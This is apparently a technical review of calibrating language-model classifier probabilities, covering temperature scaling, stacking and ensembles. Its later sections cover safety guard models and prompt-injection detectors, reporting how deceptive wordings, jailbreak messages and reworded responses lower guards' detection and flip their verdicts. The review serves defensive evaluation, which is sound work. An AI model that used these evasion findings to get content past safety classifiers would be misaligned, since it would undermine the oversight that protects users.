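A small labelled sample can help the user detect and correct errors in a combined probability. A correction fitted on those labels can move the probability outside the range of the individual prompts' probabilities, which no weighted average can do. The user must either correct each prompt's probabilities before averaging them or average first and correct only the average.

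### What labels can fit

Temperature scaling needs the fewest labels because it fits only one number. The user tries many temperatures on the labelled items and keeps the one with the lowest log loss. Platt scaling, an older method for two classes, fits an offset as well as a slope:

corrected log-odds = a × log-odds + b

Suppose a prompt doubles the true log-odds and then adds 1.1, so that a true probability of 0.70 becomes 0.94. A temperature of 2 lowers this to 0.80, which is still above 0.70 because half of the offset remains. Platt scaling with a = 0.5 and b = −0.55 also removes that remainder and gives exactly 0.70.

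Stacked logistic regression extends this to several prompts by giving each one its own weight:

corrected log-odds = b + w₁ × (log-odds from prompt 1) + … + w_K × (log-odds from prompt K)

Three prompts gave the negative review Positive probabilities of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. With weights of one third and b = −2, the corrected log-odds are 1.48 − 2 = −0.52, which is a Positive probability of 0.37.

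The weights also don't have to sum to one, unlike those in BayesPE. For the two independent signals of 0.80 in the earlier example, giving each a weight of 1 produces the correct 0.94. A sum above one can therefore undo the underconfidence that comes from averaging calibrated prompts. For two copies of one signal, the weights should sum to one, or to 0.5 if both copies double the true log-odds.

When two prompts are nearly identical, stacking weights of 3 and −2 give almost the same predictions as weights of 0.5 and 0.5, so fitting on a small sample can produce extreme weights that fail on new items. The usual remedy is to penalize large weights.

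### Supervised Calibration step by step

Gundem and colleagues designed a correction for few-shot prompts that requires no labels beyond the examples already in the prompt. They call it Supervised Calibration. It starts from their argument that prior corrections only move the decision threshold, because they adjust only the model's estimate of how common each class is. Supervised Calibration also allows for errors in the model's estimate of how typical the text is of each class. It approximates both errors with a straight line for each class c:

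corrected log-odds of c = slope of c × (log-odds of c against a reference class) + offset of c

With n classes, this takes 2(n − 1) numbers. With two classes it is the same formula as Platt scaling.

The method gets training data by holding out some of the prompt's own examples. If the prompt has four examples, there are 12 ways to pick two of them in order, and each pair makes a shorter prompt, which Gundem and colleagues call a sub-context. The model labels the two examples left out of each sub-context, which yields 24 predictions with known answers. These come from only four texts, so they carry much less information than 24 separate labelled items would. Gundem and colleagues list this dependence among the problems their theory doesn't yet handle.

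The fitting minimises log loss subject to two restrictions. One of them, the trust region, limits how far the correction may depart from the model's own answers, and is looser when the model was less accurate on the held-out examples. With two classes and an accuracy of at least 90%, the offset can be at most 0.36 times the slope. Between 50% and 70%, the slope only has to be non-negative, and below 50% there is no restriction, so the correction may reverse the scores. The trust region restricts the ratio of offset to slope but not the size of the slope, so it never prevents the method from lowering an overconfident model's confidence.

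The other restriction is a penalty for giving the same text different corrected probabilities in different sub-contexts. As printed, the penalty is a cross-entropy, so even when the sub-contexts agree, it is lower for more extreme probabilities. With two classes, it is 1.39 if two sub-contexts both give a probability of 0.50, but only 0.11 if both give 0.99. Gundem and colleagues do not discuss this side effect, which could make the corrected probabilities too extreme.

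The method fits one set of slopes and offsets for each number of examples, shared by all sub-contexts of that size. To label a new item, it runs several sub-contexts of each size, corrects each result and averages the corrected probabilities. It doesn't learn a separate correction for each wording, and each dataset had only one template, so the results can't show whether separate corrections would help.

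### What Supervised Calibration achieved

Gundem and colleagues tested three open models with about 7 billion parameters on nine datasets. Macro-F1 was on average 11.1 points higher than with no correction and 7.1 points higher than with batch calibration, which subtracts the average score over unlabelled items. The table averages their results over the three models. The tests with four examples left out the two datasets with more than four classes.

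| Examples in the prompt | Measure | No correction | Batch calibration | Supervised Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Macro-F1 | 64.4 | 68.3 | 70.9 |
| 4 | Accuracy | 72.6% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| 8 | Macro-F1 | 56.6 | 60.5 | 70.4 |
| 8 | Accuracy | 65.1% | 67.2% | 73.2% |
| 16 | Macro-F1 | 57.3 | 61.4 | 70.4 |
| 16 | Accuracy | 65.8% | 68.0% | 72.9% |

The average gains in accuracy are about half as large, at 5.3 and 3.4 points. Macro-F1 counts every class equally, so it rises sharply when a model starts predicting a class it had not predicted before. With four examples, batch calibration was slightly more accurate, probably because four are too few to fit slopes reliably.

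The comparison also favours Supervised Calibration because it averages over many sub-contexts, while the competing corrections used a single prompt. Using more sub-contexts, and more sizes of sub-context, improved its results. We can't tell how much of the gain came from the slopes without a test of batch calibration averaged over the same sub-contexts.

The best evidence for fitting slopes comes from five-way film-review sentiment (SST-5) with Qwen2-7B and eight examples. Accuracy was 24% with no correction, about the same with prior corrections, and 44% with Supervised Calibration. When Gundem and colleagues fixed the slopes at one and fitted only offsets, accuracy was 22%. For "negative" against "very negative", the fitted slope was −0.19 and the offset −1.29. A slope this close to zero removes most of the model's distinction between the two classes, and its negative sign reverses the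 rest.

Other models did not need this on the same task. With eight examples, contextual calibration, which only adds offsets, was 50% accurate with Llama 2 and 54% accurate with Mistral, compared with 46% and 49% for Supervised Calibration. However, Supervised Calibration had much better macro-F1 with both models.

The two restrictions seem to matter. In one test, fitting without them reduced accuracy from 75.9% to 72.9%, while fitting with both raised it to 78.8%.

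The method is slow because each sub-context requires another run of the model. With four examples in the prompt, labelling 256 items took 22.9 seconds with one sub-context of each size and 135.0 seconds with six, compared with about 10.5 seconds for the other methods. With eight examples, six sub-contexts took 260.3 seconds, after a one-time fitting step that took 490 seconds.

Gundem and colleagues report only accuracy and macro-F1, not ECE, log loss or Brier score. Supervised Calibration might produce good probabilities because it is fitted by minimising log loss, but the few, dependent training cases and the reward for certainty are reasons for doubt. The method is a promising way to choose labels, but it is not yet known whether its probabilities are calibrated.

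### Correcting first or averaging first

The clearest experiment on the order of correcting and averaging predates the work on prompts. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, trained groups of image-recognition networks and tried the two steps in different orders. The table shows their results on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The Brier score sums over the classes.

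| Predictor | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 70.8% | 0.098 | 1.17 | 0.411 |
| One network with a temperature | 70.8% | 0.021 | 1.07 | 0.396 |
| Average of uncorrected networks | 78.4% | 0.059 | 0.782 | 0.308 |
| Average of corrected networks | 78.4% | 0.132 | 0.859 | 0.331 |
| Average, then one temperature | 78.4% | 0.034 | 0.770 | 0.303 |

Correcting each network before averaging made the averaged probabilities worse on all three measures. The corrected networks were each nearly calibrated, so averaging them produced strong underconfidence. The uncorrected networks were overconfident, and averaging happened to cancel part of that overconfidence.

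Rahaman and Thiery also tried a single temperature shared by all the networks, chosen to optimize their average rather than the individual networks. This worked about as well as correcting the average directly. Each network remained slightly overconfident, but their average was nearly calibrated. The problem therefore comes from calibrating each member on its own. A user who corrects prompts separately can avoid most of it by fitting one more temperature to the average of the corrected predictions.

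Fitting a temperature also worked with few labels. In one test, the average of 30 networks trained on about 1,000 images from ten classes had an ECE of 0.139. A temperature fitted on 50 labelled images lowered this to 0.033, with a standard deviation of 0.019 across choices of the 50 images. More flexible corrections, with separate parameters for each class, overfitted such small samples.

These networks were trained on blended pairs of images, which made them underconfident even before averaging, so the best temperature was below one, which makes probabilities more extreme. A post-trained model's predictions from individual prompts are usually overconfident, and they probably disagree less than those of separately trained networks. Their average may still need a temperature above one, and correcting each prompt before averaging should do less harm than it did with the networks.

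### Using the disagreement between members

A single correction applied after averaging assigns the same corrected probability to all items with the same average, however much the prompts disagree. For example, if two prompts both give one item a probability of 0.80 and give another item 0.98 and 0.62, both items average 0.80 and so get the same corrected probability.

Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, add one number that controls how much this disagreement counts. With two classes, their correction for member k is

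corrected log-odds of k = (mean log-odds + d × (log-odds of k − mean log-odds)) / T

They convert the results to probabilities and average them, choosing T and d together to minimise log loss on labelled data. Setting d to 1 applies the same temperature to every member before averaging. Setting d to 0 gives the log-odds average with a temperature. Values of d above 1 exaggerate the disagreement between members.

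With T = 1 and d = 1.5, the item the prompts agreed on stays at 0.80. For the item they disagreed on, the probabilities move apart to 0.99 and 0.41, and their average falls to 0.70. The correction lowers confidence where the prompts disagree without lowering it everywhere.

Heiss and colleagues tested this on six text-classification datasets, each with its full training set and with a tenth of it. Their ensembles contained 5 or 50 language models fine-tuned (trained further) on the task. The method lowered log loss by up to 15% compared with existing corrections. On most datasets, five models with both numbers fitted did better than 50 models with a temperature fitted to their average.

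It also improved AUC, as did correcting the members separately before averaging. Fitting a temperature after averaging left AUC unchanged. So averaging first gave better calibration in the image experiments, but in these text experiments it did not improve ranking as the other methods did.

This is the most promising way to combine several prompts with a correction, since it needs only two numbers and covers both kinds of average. But the evidence comes from fine-tuned models with at most 770 million parameters, and Heiss and colleagues fitted the correction on what they call rather large labelled sets. Prompts to one model also share more of their errors than separate models do, so their disagreement may be less informative.

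### When separate corrections should pay

In the straight-line model of a prompt's errors, a user who averages log-odds doesn't need to correct each prompt's offset separately, even if the offsets differ. Suppose two prompts have the same slope and offsets of 3 and 1. Subtracting 3 from one and 1 from the other before averaging gives the same result as averaging first and subtracting 2. If the slopes also differ, correcting each prompt and then averaging the log-odds is a special case of stacking, which needs one weight per prompt and a single offset.

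The order of correcting and averaging matters more when the user averages probabilities. Suppose two prompts have offsets of +2 and −2 in log-odds. An item with a true probability of 0.90 gets 0.99 and 0.55, which average 0.77, and an item with a true probability of 0.70 gets an average of 0.59. Removing the two offsets before averaging restores both probabilities exactly. Averaging first and then doubling the log-odds gives 0.92 and 0.68, so a single correction comes close.

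Separate corrections have a clearer advantage when different items go through different prompts, for instance when the user saves compute by drawing two of ten prompts at random for each item. The total offset then varies from item to item, so a single correction cannot remove it. Separate corrections also have a clearer advantage with vote shares, because an offset can change a prompt's vote before the votes are averaged.

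Learning a separate correction for each prompt means fitting a number of parameters that grows quickly with the number of classes. The table lists the parameter counts for five prompts and 14 classes, the number of topics in DBPedia.

| Correction | Numbers to fit |
|---|---|
| One temperature for the average | 1 |
| One temperature and one factor for disagreement | 2 |
| One temperature for each prompt | 5 |
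| Stacking, with one weight per prompt and offsets for the classes | 18 |
| Slope and offset for each class, applied to the average | 26 |
| Slope and offset for each class, for each prompt | 130 |

One class serves as the reference, so 14 classes need 13 slopes and 13 offsets.

A standard result in statistics gives a rough idea of what this means. Fitting a correction by minimising log loss on a limited sample raises the expected log loss on new items, compared with the best possible correction of that kind, by about

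(numbers to fit) / (2 × labelled items)

With 100 labels, the expected harm from overfitting is 0.005 for a temperature and 0.13 for a slope and offset per class, which is 26 numbers. In the first section's example with two classes, doubling the true log-odds raised log loss by 0.127. A correction with 26 numbers would therefore need several hundred labels before it was clearly worth using to repair a fault of that size. Fitting the five prompts' corrections separately keeps the expected harm for each prompt near that of 26 numbers, but fitting all 130 numbers together to improve the average would overfit much more.

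With two classes, a correction needs far fewer labels. An offset of 1.1 raised log loss by 0.057 in the same example, and Platt scaling fits only two numbers, so it should start to reduce log loss at about 18 labels. The formula assumes a large sample and typical items, so the number needed in practice is likely to be higher.

### How many labels it takes

Hovsepian, Liu and Murugesan (2024) found a similar threshold in an experiment at Amazon, reported in *Label with Confidence*. They used a version of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on product data to answer yes/no questions, such as whether an item was a bath towel. They fitted corrections separately for each of 12 new tasks. The table shows the mean calibration error when they drew the labelled items at random. The measure resembles ECE but gives every group of predictions equal weight.

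| Labels per task | One temperature | Slope and offset for each class |
|---|---|---|
| None (uncorrected) | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| 10 | 0.103 | 0.123 |
| 20 | 0.078 | 0.069 |
| 50 | 0.067 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 0.058 | 0.042 |

With ten labels, both corrections made the probabilities worse. With 20, the more flexible correction neither improved nor worsened them, and with 50 or more it was clearly better than a temperature, which suggests that these tasks had offsets as well as a wrong slope. The model was already fairly well calibrated, so a correction could improve it only a little, and a noisy fit could easily make it worse. For a model with an ECE of 0.25, a temperature might help with fewer labels.

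Hovsepian and colleagues also tried to choose the most useful items to label. They first corrected the model with labels from similar tasks, then made items more likely to be sampled if this correction had changed their confidence a lot. With 100 labels, the best version reduced calibration error from 0.042 to 0.038. With 50 labels, the same version did worse than random sampling (0.053 against 0.049), but a second version, which sampled from groups of items with similar changes, did better (0.044). The 12 tasks differ so much that such small gains could be due to chance. Labelling more items is the safer way to improve the correction.

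*Enhancing In-context Learning via Linear Probe Calibration* (Abbas, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that even fewer labels can be enough to improve accuracy. The method multiplies the vector of label probabilities by a learned matrix, adds a learned offset for each class and rescales the results into probabilities. With 14 classes, it has to learn 210 numbers. They all start at zero, so every class initially gets the same probability, and training runs for at most 100 passes over the data. Stopping early probably limits the overfitting that so many numbers would otherwise cause.

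GPT-2 XL reached its best accuracy with fewer than 30 extra labels on most of the datasets shown, and with only five on one of them. Abbas and colleagues also measured ECE for GPT-J prompted without worked examples.

| Task | No correction | Contextual calibration | Learned matrix and offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.059 | 0.197 | 0.046 |
| SST-5 (five-way sentiment) | 0.225 | 0.093 | 0.097 |
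| AGNews (topics) | 0.286 | 0.069 | 0.058 |
| TREC (question types) | 0.293 | 0.111 | 0.161 |
| DBPedia (14 topics) | 0.271 | 0.228 | 0.050 |
| RTE (whether one sentence follows) | 0.047 | 0.083 | 0.042 |

Learning from labels gave the lowest ECE on four of the six tasks. Contextual calibration improved ECE on four tasks but more than tripled it on SST-2, where it also lowered accuracy from 66.3% to 58.0%. The learned correction never did worse than the uncorrected model on these tasks. Abbas and colleagues chose a sample size of between 1 and 300 labelled items for each experiment, so the table doesn't show how well the correction would work with a fixed number of labelled items.

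They also tested whether the labels would have been more useful as extra examples in the prompt. With GPT-2 XL and four examples on SST-2, accuracy was 66.3%. Adding ten more examples to the prompt raised it to 68.9%, while using the same ten to fit a correction raised it to 86.2%. Fitting a correction was better in all six combinations of dataset and prompt length, although its lead over extra examples combined with contextual calibration was sometimes less than one point. GPT-2 XL is a small model from 2019, and newer models probably learn more from extra examples. But Dhar and colleagues found in 2026 that extra examples mainly improve accuracy, so using labels to fit a correction may still do more for calibration.

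### Corrections that transfer to new tasks

The need for labels would matter less if a correction learned on one task worked on another. Hovsepian and colleagues tested this by fitting corrections only on labels from other product tasks. A temperature fitted on similar tasks lowered the mean calibration error only slightly, from 0.070 to 0.068, but made the error vary less between tasks. A slope and offset for each class raised the mean error to 0.102. This makes sense if the offset depends on the question and its label words, while the slope depends more on the model.

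Dhar and colleagues transfer a rule for computing the correction instead of the correction itself. A few-shot prompt already contains labelled examples, and many open models can return their predictions for each example before processing its label. A prompt with 20 examples therefore yields 20 predictions with known answers and no additional labelling.

The calibrator, CalibFormer, is a small network with 0.61 million parameters that reads this record. For each example, it receives the two highest label probabilities, whether the previous prediction was right, and two measures of how well the model predicted the previous label. It estimates the probability that the prediction for the new item is correct. The method then finds the temperature that gives the chosen label this probability and applies it to all the labels, so the chosen label does not change.

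Dhar and colleagues trained CalibFormer on three models and ten datasets and tested it on four other models and eight other datasets. One alternative fitted a temperature for each prompt on the same record. The table shows average results with randomly chosen examples. The Brier score sums over the classes.

| Model | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, temperature | ECE, CalibFormer | Brier, uncorrected | Brier, temperature | Brier, CalibFormer |
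|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.257 | 0.091 | 0.072 | 0.646 | 0.575 | 0.560 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.209 | 0.076 | 0.055 | 0.406 | 0.372 | 0.356 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.102 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.308 | 0.321 | 0.298 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.122 | 0.082 | 0.045 | 0.246 | 0.261 | 0.223 |

For Qwen and Gemini, the temperature lowered ECE but worsened the Brier score. Each item had its own examples and therefore its own temperature, fitted on only five to eight labels in Gemini's case. Such noisy temperatures can improve calibration on average while making confidence less informative about individual items. CalibFormer improved both measures for all four models, presumably because it had learned from many other tasks how much to rely on a few labels.

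The network's design matters less than the record. A version given only the model's confidence and whether the model was right had an average ECE of 0.055, compared with 0.054 for the full version and 0.181 without correction. Even logistic regression on a summary of the record reached 0.057.

On Phi-4-mini, Dhar and colleagues also averaged the predictions over five orders of the examples. This lowered ECE only from 0.257 to 0.214, far less than temperature scaling did. When they instead chose examples similar to each item, averaging over orders gave an ECE of 0.141 and temperature scaling gave 0.084, but the Brier scores were almost equal, at 0.439 and 0.437. Averaging also raised accuracy by about one point, which temperature scaling cannot do. Dhar and colleagues did not test the two together, although Hua and colleagues had found that combination better than either step alone.

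CalibFormer can slightly worsen the calibration of a model that is already well calibrated. On a task of spotting hypothetical statements in product reviews, it raised Qwen's ECE from 0.043 to 0.063, while the temperature raised it to 0.073. The tests included only one commercial model, Gemini. The method also needs worked examples in the prompt, so it cannot help a zero-shot classifier. Because it never changes the chosen label, a model that picks one class too often will still do so, though with more appropriate confidence.

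## Whether corrections hold when the inputs change

Most experiments so far have fitted and tested corrections on items from the same dataset. Safety classifiers rarely work under such stable conditions. The share of harmful messages varies between services and over time, and some people disguise harmful messages as harmless ones.

### How a guard model gives a probability

A guard model is a language model that checks what users send to a chatbot and what the chatbot replies. Developers usually make one by training an existing model further on labelled examples. The guard reads a safety policy and a user's message, either alone or with the chatbot's response, then writes a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". As with any other prompt, the label probabilities are the probabilities of these two words, rescaled to sum to one.

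*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine open guard models on 12 datasets. All nine could judge responses, and six could also judge user messages. The lowest average ECE was 0.144 on messages, from WildGuard, and 0.114 on responses, from MD-Judge. WildGuard's ECE on messages ranged from 0.044 on one dataset to 0.338 on another, so its average is a poor predictor of its calibration on a new service.

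Several guard models gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 0.90, and they also favoured one label. On the WildGuardMix dataset, the original Llama-Guard missed 61% of the unsafe messages and flagged only 2% of the safe ones, which suggests an offset towards "safe" as well as a slope above one.

The offset also changes with the input. Liu and colleagues gave three versions of Llama-Guard a blank response to judge. After safe user messages, the models rated the blank response safe with an average probability of about 0.63. After unsafe messages, the average dropped to between 0.16 and 0.29. A blank response is harmless in both cases, so no single constant can correct the probabilities for both groups.

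### Three corrections on unfamiliar datasets

Liu and colleagues applied temperature scaling, contextual calibration and batch calibration to every guard. They fitted the temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 messages, and used it unchanged on the other datasets. For contextual calibration they used a blank space as the empty input, and for batch calibration they divided by the average label probabilities over the whole test set. The table gives the average ECE on user messages and each guard's response to the blank.

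| Guard | Probability of "safe" for a blank | No correction | Temperature | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 0.755 | 0.285 | 0.263 | 0.258 | 0.291 |
| Llama-Guard2 | 0.989 | 0.229 | 0.222 | 0.200 | 0.241 |
| Llama-Guard3 | 0.905 | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.213 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 0.294 | 0.227 | 0.228 | 0.217 | 0.295 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 0.531 | 0.220 | 0.217 | 0.218 | 0.287 |
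| WildGuard | 0.995 | 0.144 | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.213 |

Contextual calibration helped five of the six guards a little but made WildGuard much worse. The method treats any preference the model shows on an empty input as bias, but an empty message is harmless, so a good guard should call it safe. WildGuard gives the empty message a 0.995 probability of being safe, and correcting for this subtracts 5.3 from the log-odds of "safe" for every message. A message's probability of being safe can fall from 0.98 to 0.20 as a result.

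Contextual calibration's push towards "unsafe" made WildGuard almost perfectly calibrated on two datasets that contain only unsafe messages, where its ECE fell from 0.044 to 0.002 and from 0.063 to 0.001. But on the OpenAI Moderation dataset, where 31% of the messages are unsafe, its ECE rose from 0.338 to 0.587. The Llama-Guard models improved on average because they had missed many unsafe messages, and the push roughly corrected that bias. When the guards classified responses, contextual calibration raised the average ECE of seven of the nine, including MD-Judge, whose ECE rose from 0.114 to 0.333.

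Temperature scaling was safer but helped little on user messages. The averages in the table include XSTest, the dataset used to set the temperature. When XSTest is excluded, three guards improved and three got worse, and none changed by more than about 0.01. On responses, the same temperatures lowered the average ECE of eight guards by 0.005 to 0.033, but MD-Judge's rose from 0.114 to 0.145.

Temperature scaling worked much better when the labelled data resembled the test data. A temperature fitted on 100 labelled examples from WildGuardMix's training set reduced Llama-Guard's ECE on that dataset's messages from 0.286 to 0.199, while the temperature from XSTest reduced it only to 0.260. The other two Llama-Guard versions showed the same pattern.

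### When the share of unsafe messages changes

Batch calibration raised the average ECE of each of the six guards on user messages. ECE rose most on datasets where nearly all the messages have the same label. On SimpleSafetyTests, which contains 100 unsafe messages and no safe ones, Llama-Guard3's ECE rose from 0.076 to 0.249.

Suppose every message is unsafe and a guard gives each of them a probability of 0.95. Its average for "unsafe" is then 0.95 and its average for "safe" is 0.05. Batch calibration divides by these averages:

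0.95 / 0.95 = 1 for unsafe, and 0.05 / 0.05 = 1 for safe

After rescaling, each message has a probability of 0.50. If one message had started slightly lower, at 0.90, it would end at about 0.32, and the guard would call it safe. The correction treats the content of the batch as if it were a bias in the guard. On WildGuardMix, where 44% of the messages are unsafe, batch calibration lowered the ECE of five of the six guards. On ToxicChat, where 13% are unsafe, it raised the ECE of all six.

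A change in how common the classes are is called label shift. If the old and new shares are both known, the adjustment is simple:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log-odds of the new share − log-odds of the old share

Suppose a guard model is calibrated on data in which half of the messages are unsafe, and it gives a message a 0.90 probability of being unsafe. On a service where only 5% of messages are unsafe, the correction changes the log-odds from 2.197 to 2.197 − 2.944 = −0.747, which lowers the probability to 0.32. This correction is exact if the proportions of safe and unsafe messages have changed but the kinds of messages within each group have not.

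A label's share of the new inputs is usually unknown. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes a method that Saerens and colleagues published in 2002 for estimating this share without labeling the new inputs. The user starts with the old share as the estimate, adjusts all the probabilities to fit it, averages them to get a new estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles.

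For example, suppose a guard gives every message a probability of either 0.90 or 0.10 of being unsafe, and is calibrated on balanced data. On a service where 10% of messages are unsafe, 18% of messages get 0.90. The successive estimates of the unsafe share are 0.50, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.13, and they converge to the correct value of 0.10.

The method requires probabilities that are calibrated on the old data. If the guard's log-odds are doubled, so that it reports 0.988 and 0.012 for the same messages, the estimate settles at 0.17 instead of 0.10. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) adds that the classifier must be reasonably accurate, a condition that later work rarely mentions.

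Batch calibration and this method both start from the average label probability. Batch calibration is based on the assumption that a high average for "unsafe" comes from the guard, and this method on the assumption that it comes from the messages. The average alone is not enough to determine which is true.

Someone who has measured a guard's error rates on labelled data has another option:

share of unsafe = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

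With a detection rate of 0.90, a false-alarm rate of 0.10 and 18% of messages flagged, the estimated true share is (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.10. This estimate does not require calibrated probabilities. In simulations of language models that grade answers, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) found that an estimate based on known error rates stayed unbiased when the true share of correct answers changed, provided the error rates stayed the same.

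People who write deceptive messages change those error rates. If they find wordings that cut the detection rate from 0.90 to 0.30, the guard flags 12% of messages and the formula gives an unsafe share of 0.025, although the true share is still 0.10. Using that estimate to adjust the guard's probabilities that messages are unsafe would lower them when they should be raised.

### Messages written to deceive

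Liu and colleagues also tested the guards on messages that people or programs had written to get past safety measures. WildGuard had the best F1, 0.928, but its ECE was 0.349. The other five guards had ECEs between 0.404 and 0.693.

WildGuard's F1 and ECE are hard to reconcile if overconfidence is its only fault. If every message in the set counts as unsafe, an F1 of 0.928 means that WildGuard flagged about 87% of them. Even if it had assigned full confidence to every verdict, its ECE would be only 0.13, which is lower than the reported figure. Either WildGuard also assigned far too little confidence to many correct verdicts, or the two figures were computed from different labels.

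Contextual calibration lowered ECE on these messages for five of the six guards, and WildGuard's fell to 0.262. These drops are weak evidence of better calibration, because any correction that pushes towards "unsafe" does well on a set of unsafe messages. Aegis-Guard-Defensive's ECE rose from 0.404 to 0.545. It was the only guard that leaned towards "unsafe" on the blank input, so the correction pushed it towards "safe". Temperature scaling changed ECE by less than 0.04 for every guard.

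Guards were usually better calibrated on the responses to these messages than on the messages themselves, but their calibration still varied with the chatbot that wrote the response. WildGuard's ECE was 0.092 on one chatbot's responses and 0.373 on another's. Chance may account for part of the gap, since there were only about 60 responses from each.

### Newer guards and judges

More recent work gives little reason to think the problem has gone away. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared six general-purpose models and four guards on about 1,400 items from seven safety datasets, half of them harmful. All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Fitting one temperature per model cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, a far larger gain than Liu and colleagues got from theirs. But Hu fitted each temperature on half of the pooled items and tested it on the other half, so the inputs had not changed.

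The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, so one model's temperature would not suit another. The correction also left large classification errors. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items both before and after it, although its ECE fell from 0.368 to 0.118. The guard models had an average ECE of 0.13 on datasets that did not overlap with their known training data, compared with 0.205 for the general models, but two of the four guard models missed more than a third of the harmful items.

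Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) ran a harsher test in *From Detection to Decision*. The task was to detect prompt injection, meaning instructions planted in a text to redirect the AI system that reads it. Attacks made up 88.2% of the 47,611 test inputs. The researchers compared Meta's small detector Prompt Guard 2, the commercial classifier Jev, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which output its probability in words. They fitted temperatures for Prompt Guard 2 and GPT-5.5 on separate labelled data. The last two rows of the table show constant predictions for comparison.

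| Source of the probability | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86 million parameters) | 0.821 | 5.06 | 0.817 |
| Prompt Guard 2 with a temperature | 0.571 | 1.10 | 0.439 |
| Jev | 0.541 | 1.43 | 0.440 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.221 | 0.66 | 0.163 |
| GPT-5.5 with a temperature | 0.269 | 0.55 | 0.165 |
| 0.50 for every input | 0.382 | 0.69 | 0.250 |
| 0.882 for every input | 0 | 0.36 | 0.104 |

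On all three measures, Jev and the corrected Prompt Guard 2 did worse than answering 0.50 every time. Prompt Guard 2 missed 93% of the attacks at the usual cut-off, and changing the temperature would not help it detect any of them. A higher temperature would still have lowered its log loss, because a high enough temperature brings every probability close to 0.50, which scored better. So the best temperature for the labelled data was too low for the test inputs.

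GPT-5.5 did much better, but the temperature improved its log loss while making its ECE worse. It also had a higher log loss than a constant prediction of 88.2%, the share of attacks in the test. Nobody would know that share in practice, and it results from how Lan and colleagues assembled the test. Still, the comparison shows how much a wrong assumption about class frequency can raise the log loss of even a model that ranks inputs well (GPT-5.5's AUC was 0.897).

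When attacks are rare, ECE can look good even if a detector misses most of them. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested Prompt Guard 2 on 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents. ECE was 0.062 over the whole set, but on the attacks alone, the detector's probability of an attack fell short of 1 by an average of 0.907. Because attacks made up 7% of the set, that gap adds only about 0.065 to the overall figure.

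The gap on the attacks is not enough to establish Biswas's claim that the detector is miscalibrated on them. A forecaster who gave all 838 documents a probability of 0.07 would be calibrated and would still have a gap of 0.93 on the attacks. The detector gave the attacks an average probability of only 0.093, so a cut-off of 0.50 would miss at least four-fifths of them. A lower cut-off could catch more if the attacks still scored higher than the harmless documents, but the average does not show whether they did.

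General models that judge whether a chatbot's response is harmful have similar trouble. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the style of responses could increase the share of harmful responses a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges' average accuracy was only slightly better than chance.

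That sample was unusually hard because it contained only responses that another automatic judge had flagged, and human readers considered 22% of them harmful. Accuracy on ordinary responses should be higher. But if the judges' errors were independent, the other four should have done fairly well on responses the first one misjudged. Their poor results suggest that different judges make many of the same mistakes.

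### Whether several instructions help

I found no direct test of whether averaging over several instructions improves a text classifier's probabilities on deceptive messages. In the closest experiment, by Slyman and colleagues, GPT-4o compared pairs of equally suitable images, so the correct confidence was 0.50. Averaging over five instructions lowered mean confidence from 0.84 to 0.68. Ten instructions lowered it to 0.66 and twenty to 0.65, so most of the remaining overconfidence was common to all the instructions.

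More labels made the overconfidence slightly worse when BayesPE learned its weights. With ten instructions, mean confidence rose from 0.713 to 0.720 as the number of labelled pairs increased from five to 50. This may be because the labelled pairs, whose images were damaged, did not resemble the test pairs. Equal weights cannot overfit to mismatched pairs because they are not learned from labels.

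Research on medical images also suggests that gains from averaging may not hold when the inputs change. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) combined five versions of a model trained from different random starting points. On images from a familiar source, the combination was better calibrated than a single model with a temperature. On images from a new source, the temperature gave the lowest ECE, and the combination was no better than a single version. The five versions' accuracy on the new images ranged from 52% to 92%, and averaging them did not match the best one. This evidence is only indirect, because different instructions to one model may behave differently from separately trained versions.

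Hu reworded the safety policy for four models on three datasets, and in 11 of 12 cases the model still made the same kind of error more often, either false alarms or misses. The size of the imbalance could change a great deal. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's false-alarm rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 49%, while misses stayed at about 1%. Averaging over such rewordings would leave an imbalance in the same direction.

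Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" had a stronger effect, and reversed the direction of the tilt in four of the 12 cases. On one dataset, Gemma-2-9B's false alarms fell from 25% to 6%, while its misses rose from 12% to 30%. This is a reason to use both letter orders equally often when combining several instructions, since the tilts can partly cancel. Hu did not test this combination, and each dataset had only about 200 items.

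Rewording the content instead of the instruction runs into a different difficulty. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, had a model reword chatbot responses and checked whether six guards changed their verdicts. For responses that Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) had confidently called unsafe, at least one rewording was called safe in half of the cases. For responses it had confidently called safe, a verdict changed in only 0.25% of cases. (Some rewordings probably changed the meaning, because the filter meant to remove those was far from perfect.)

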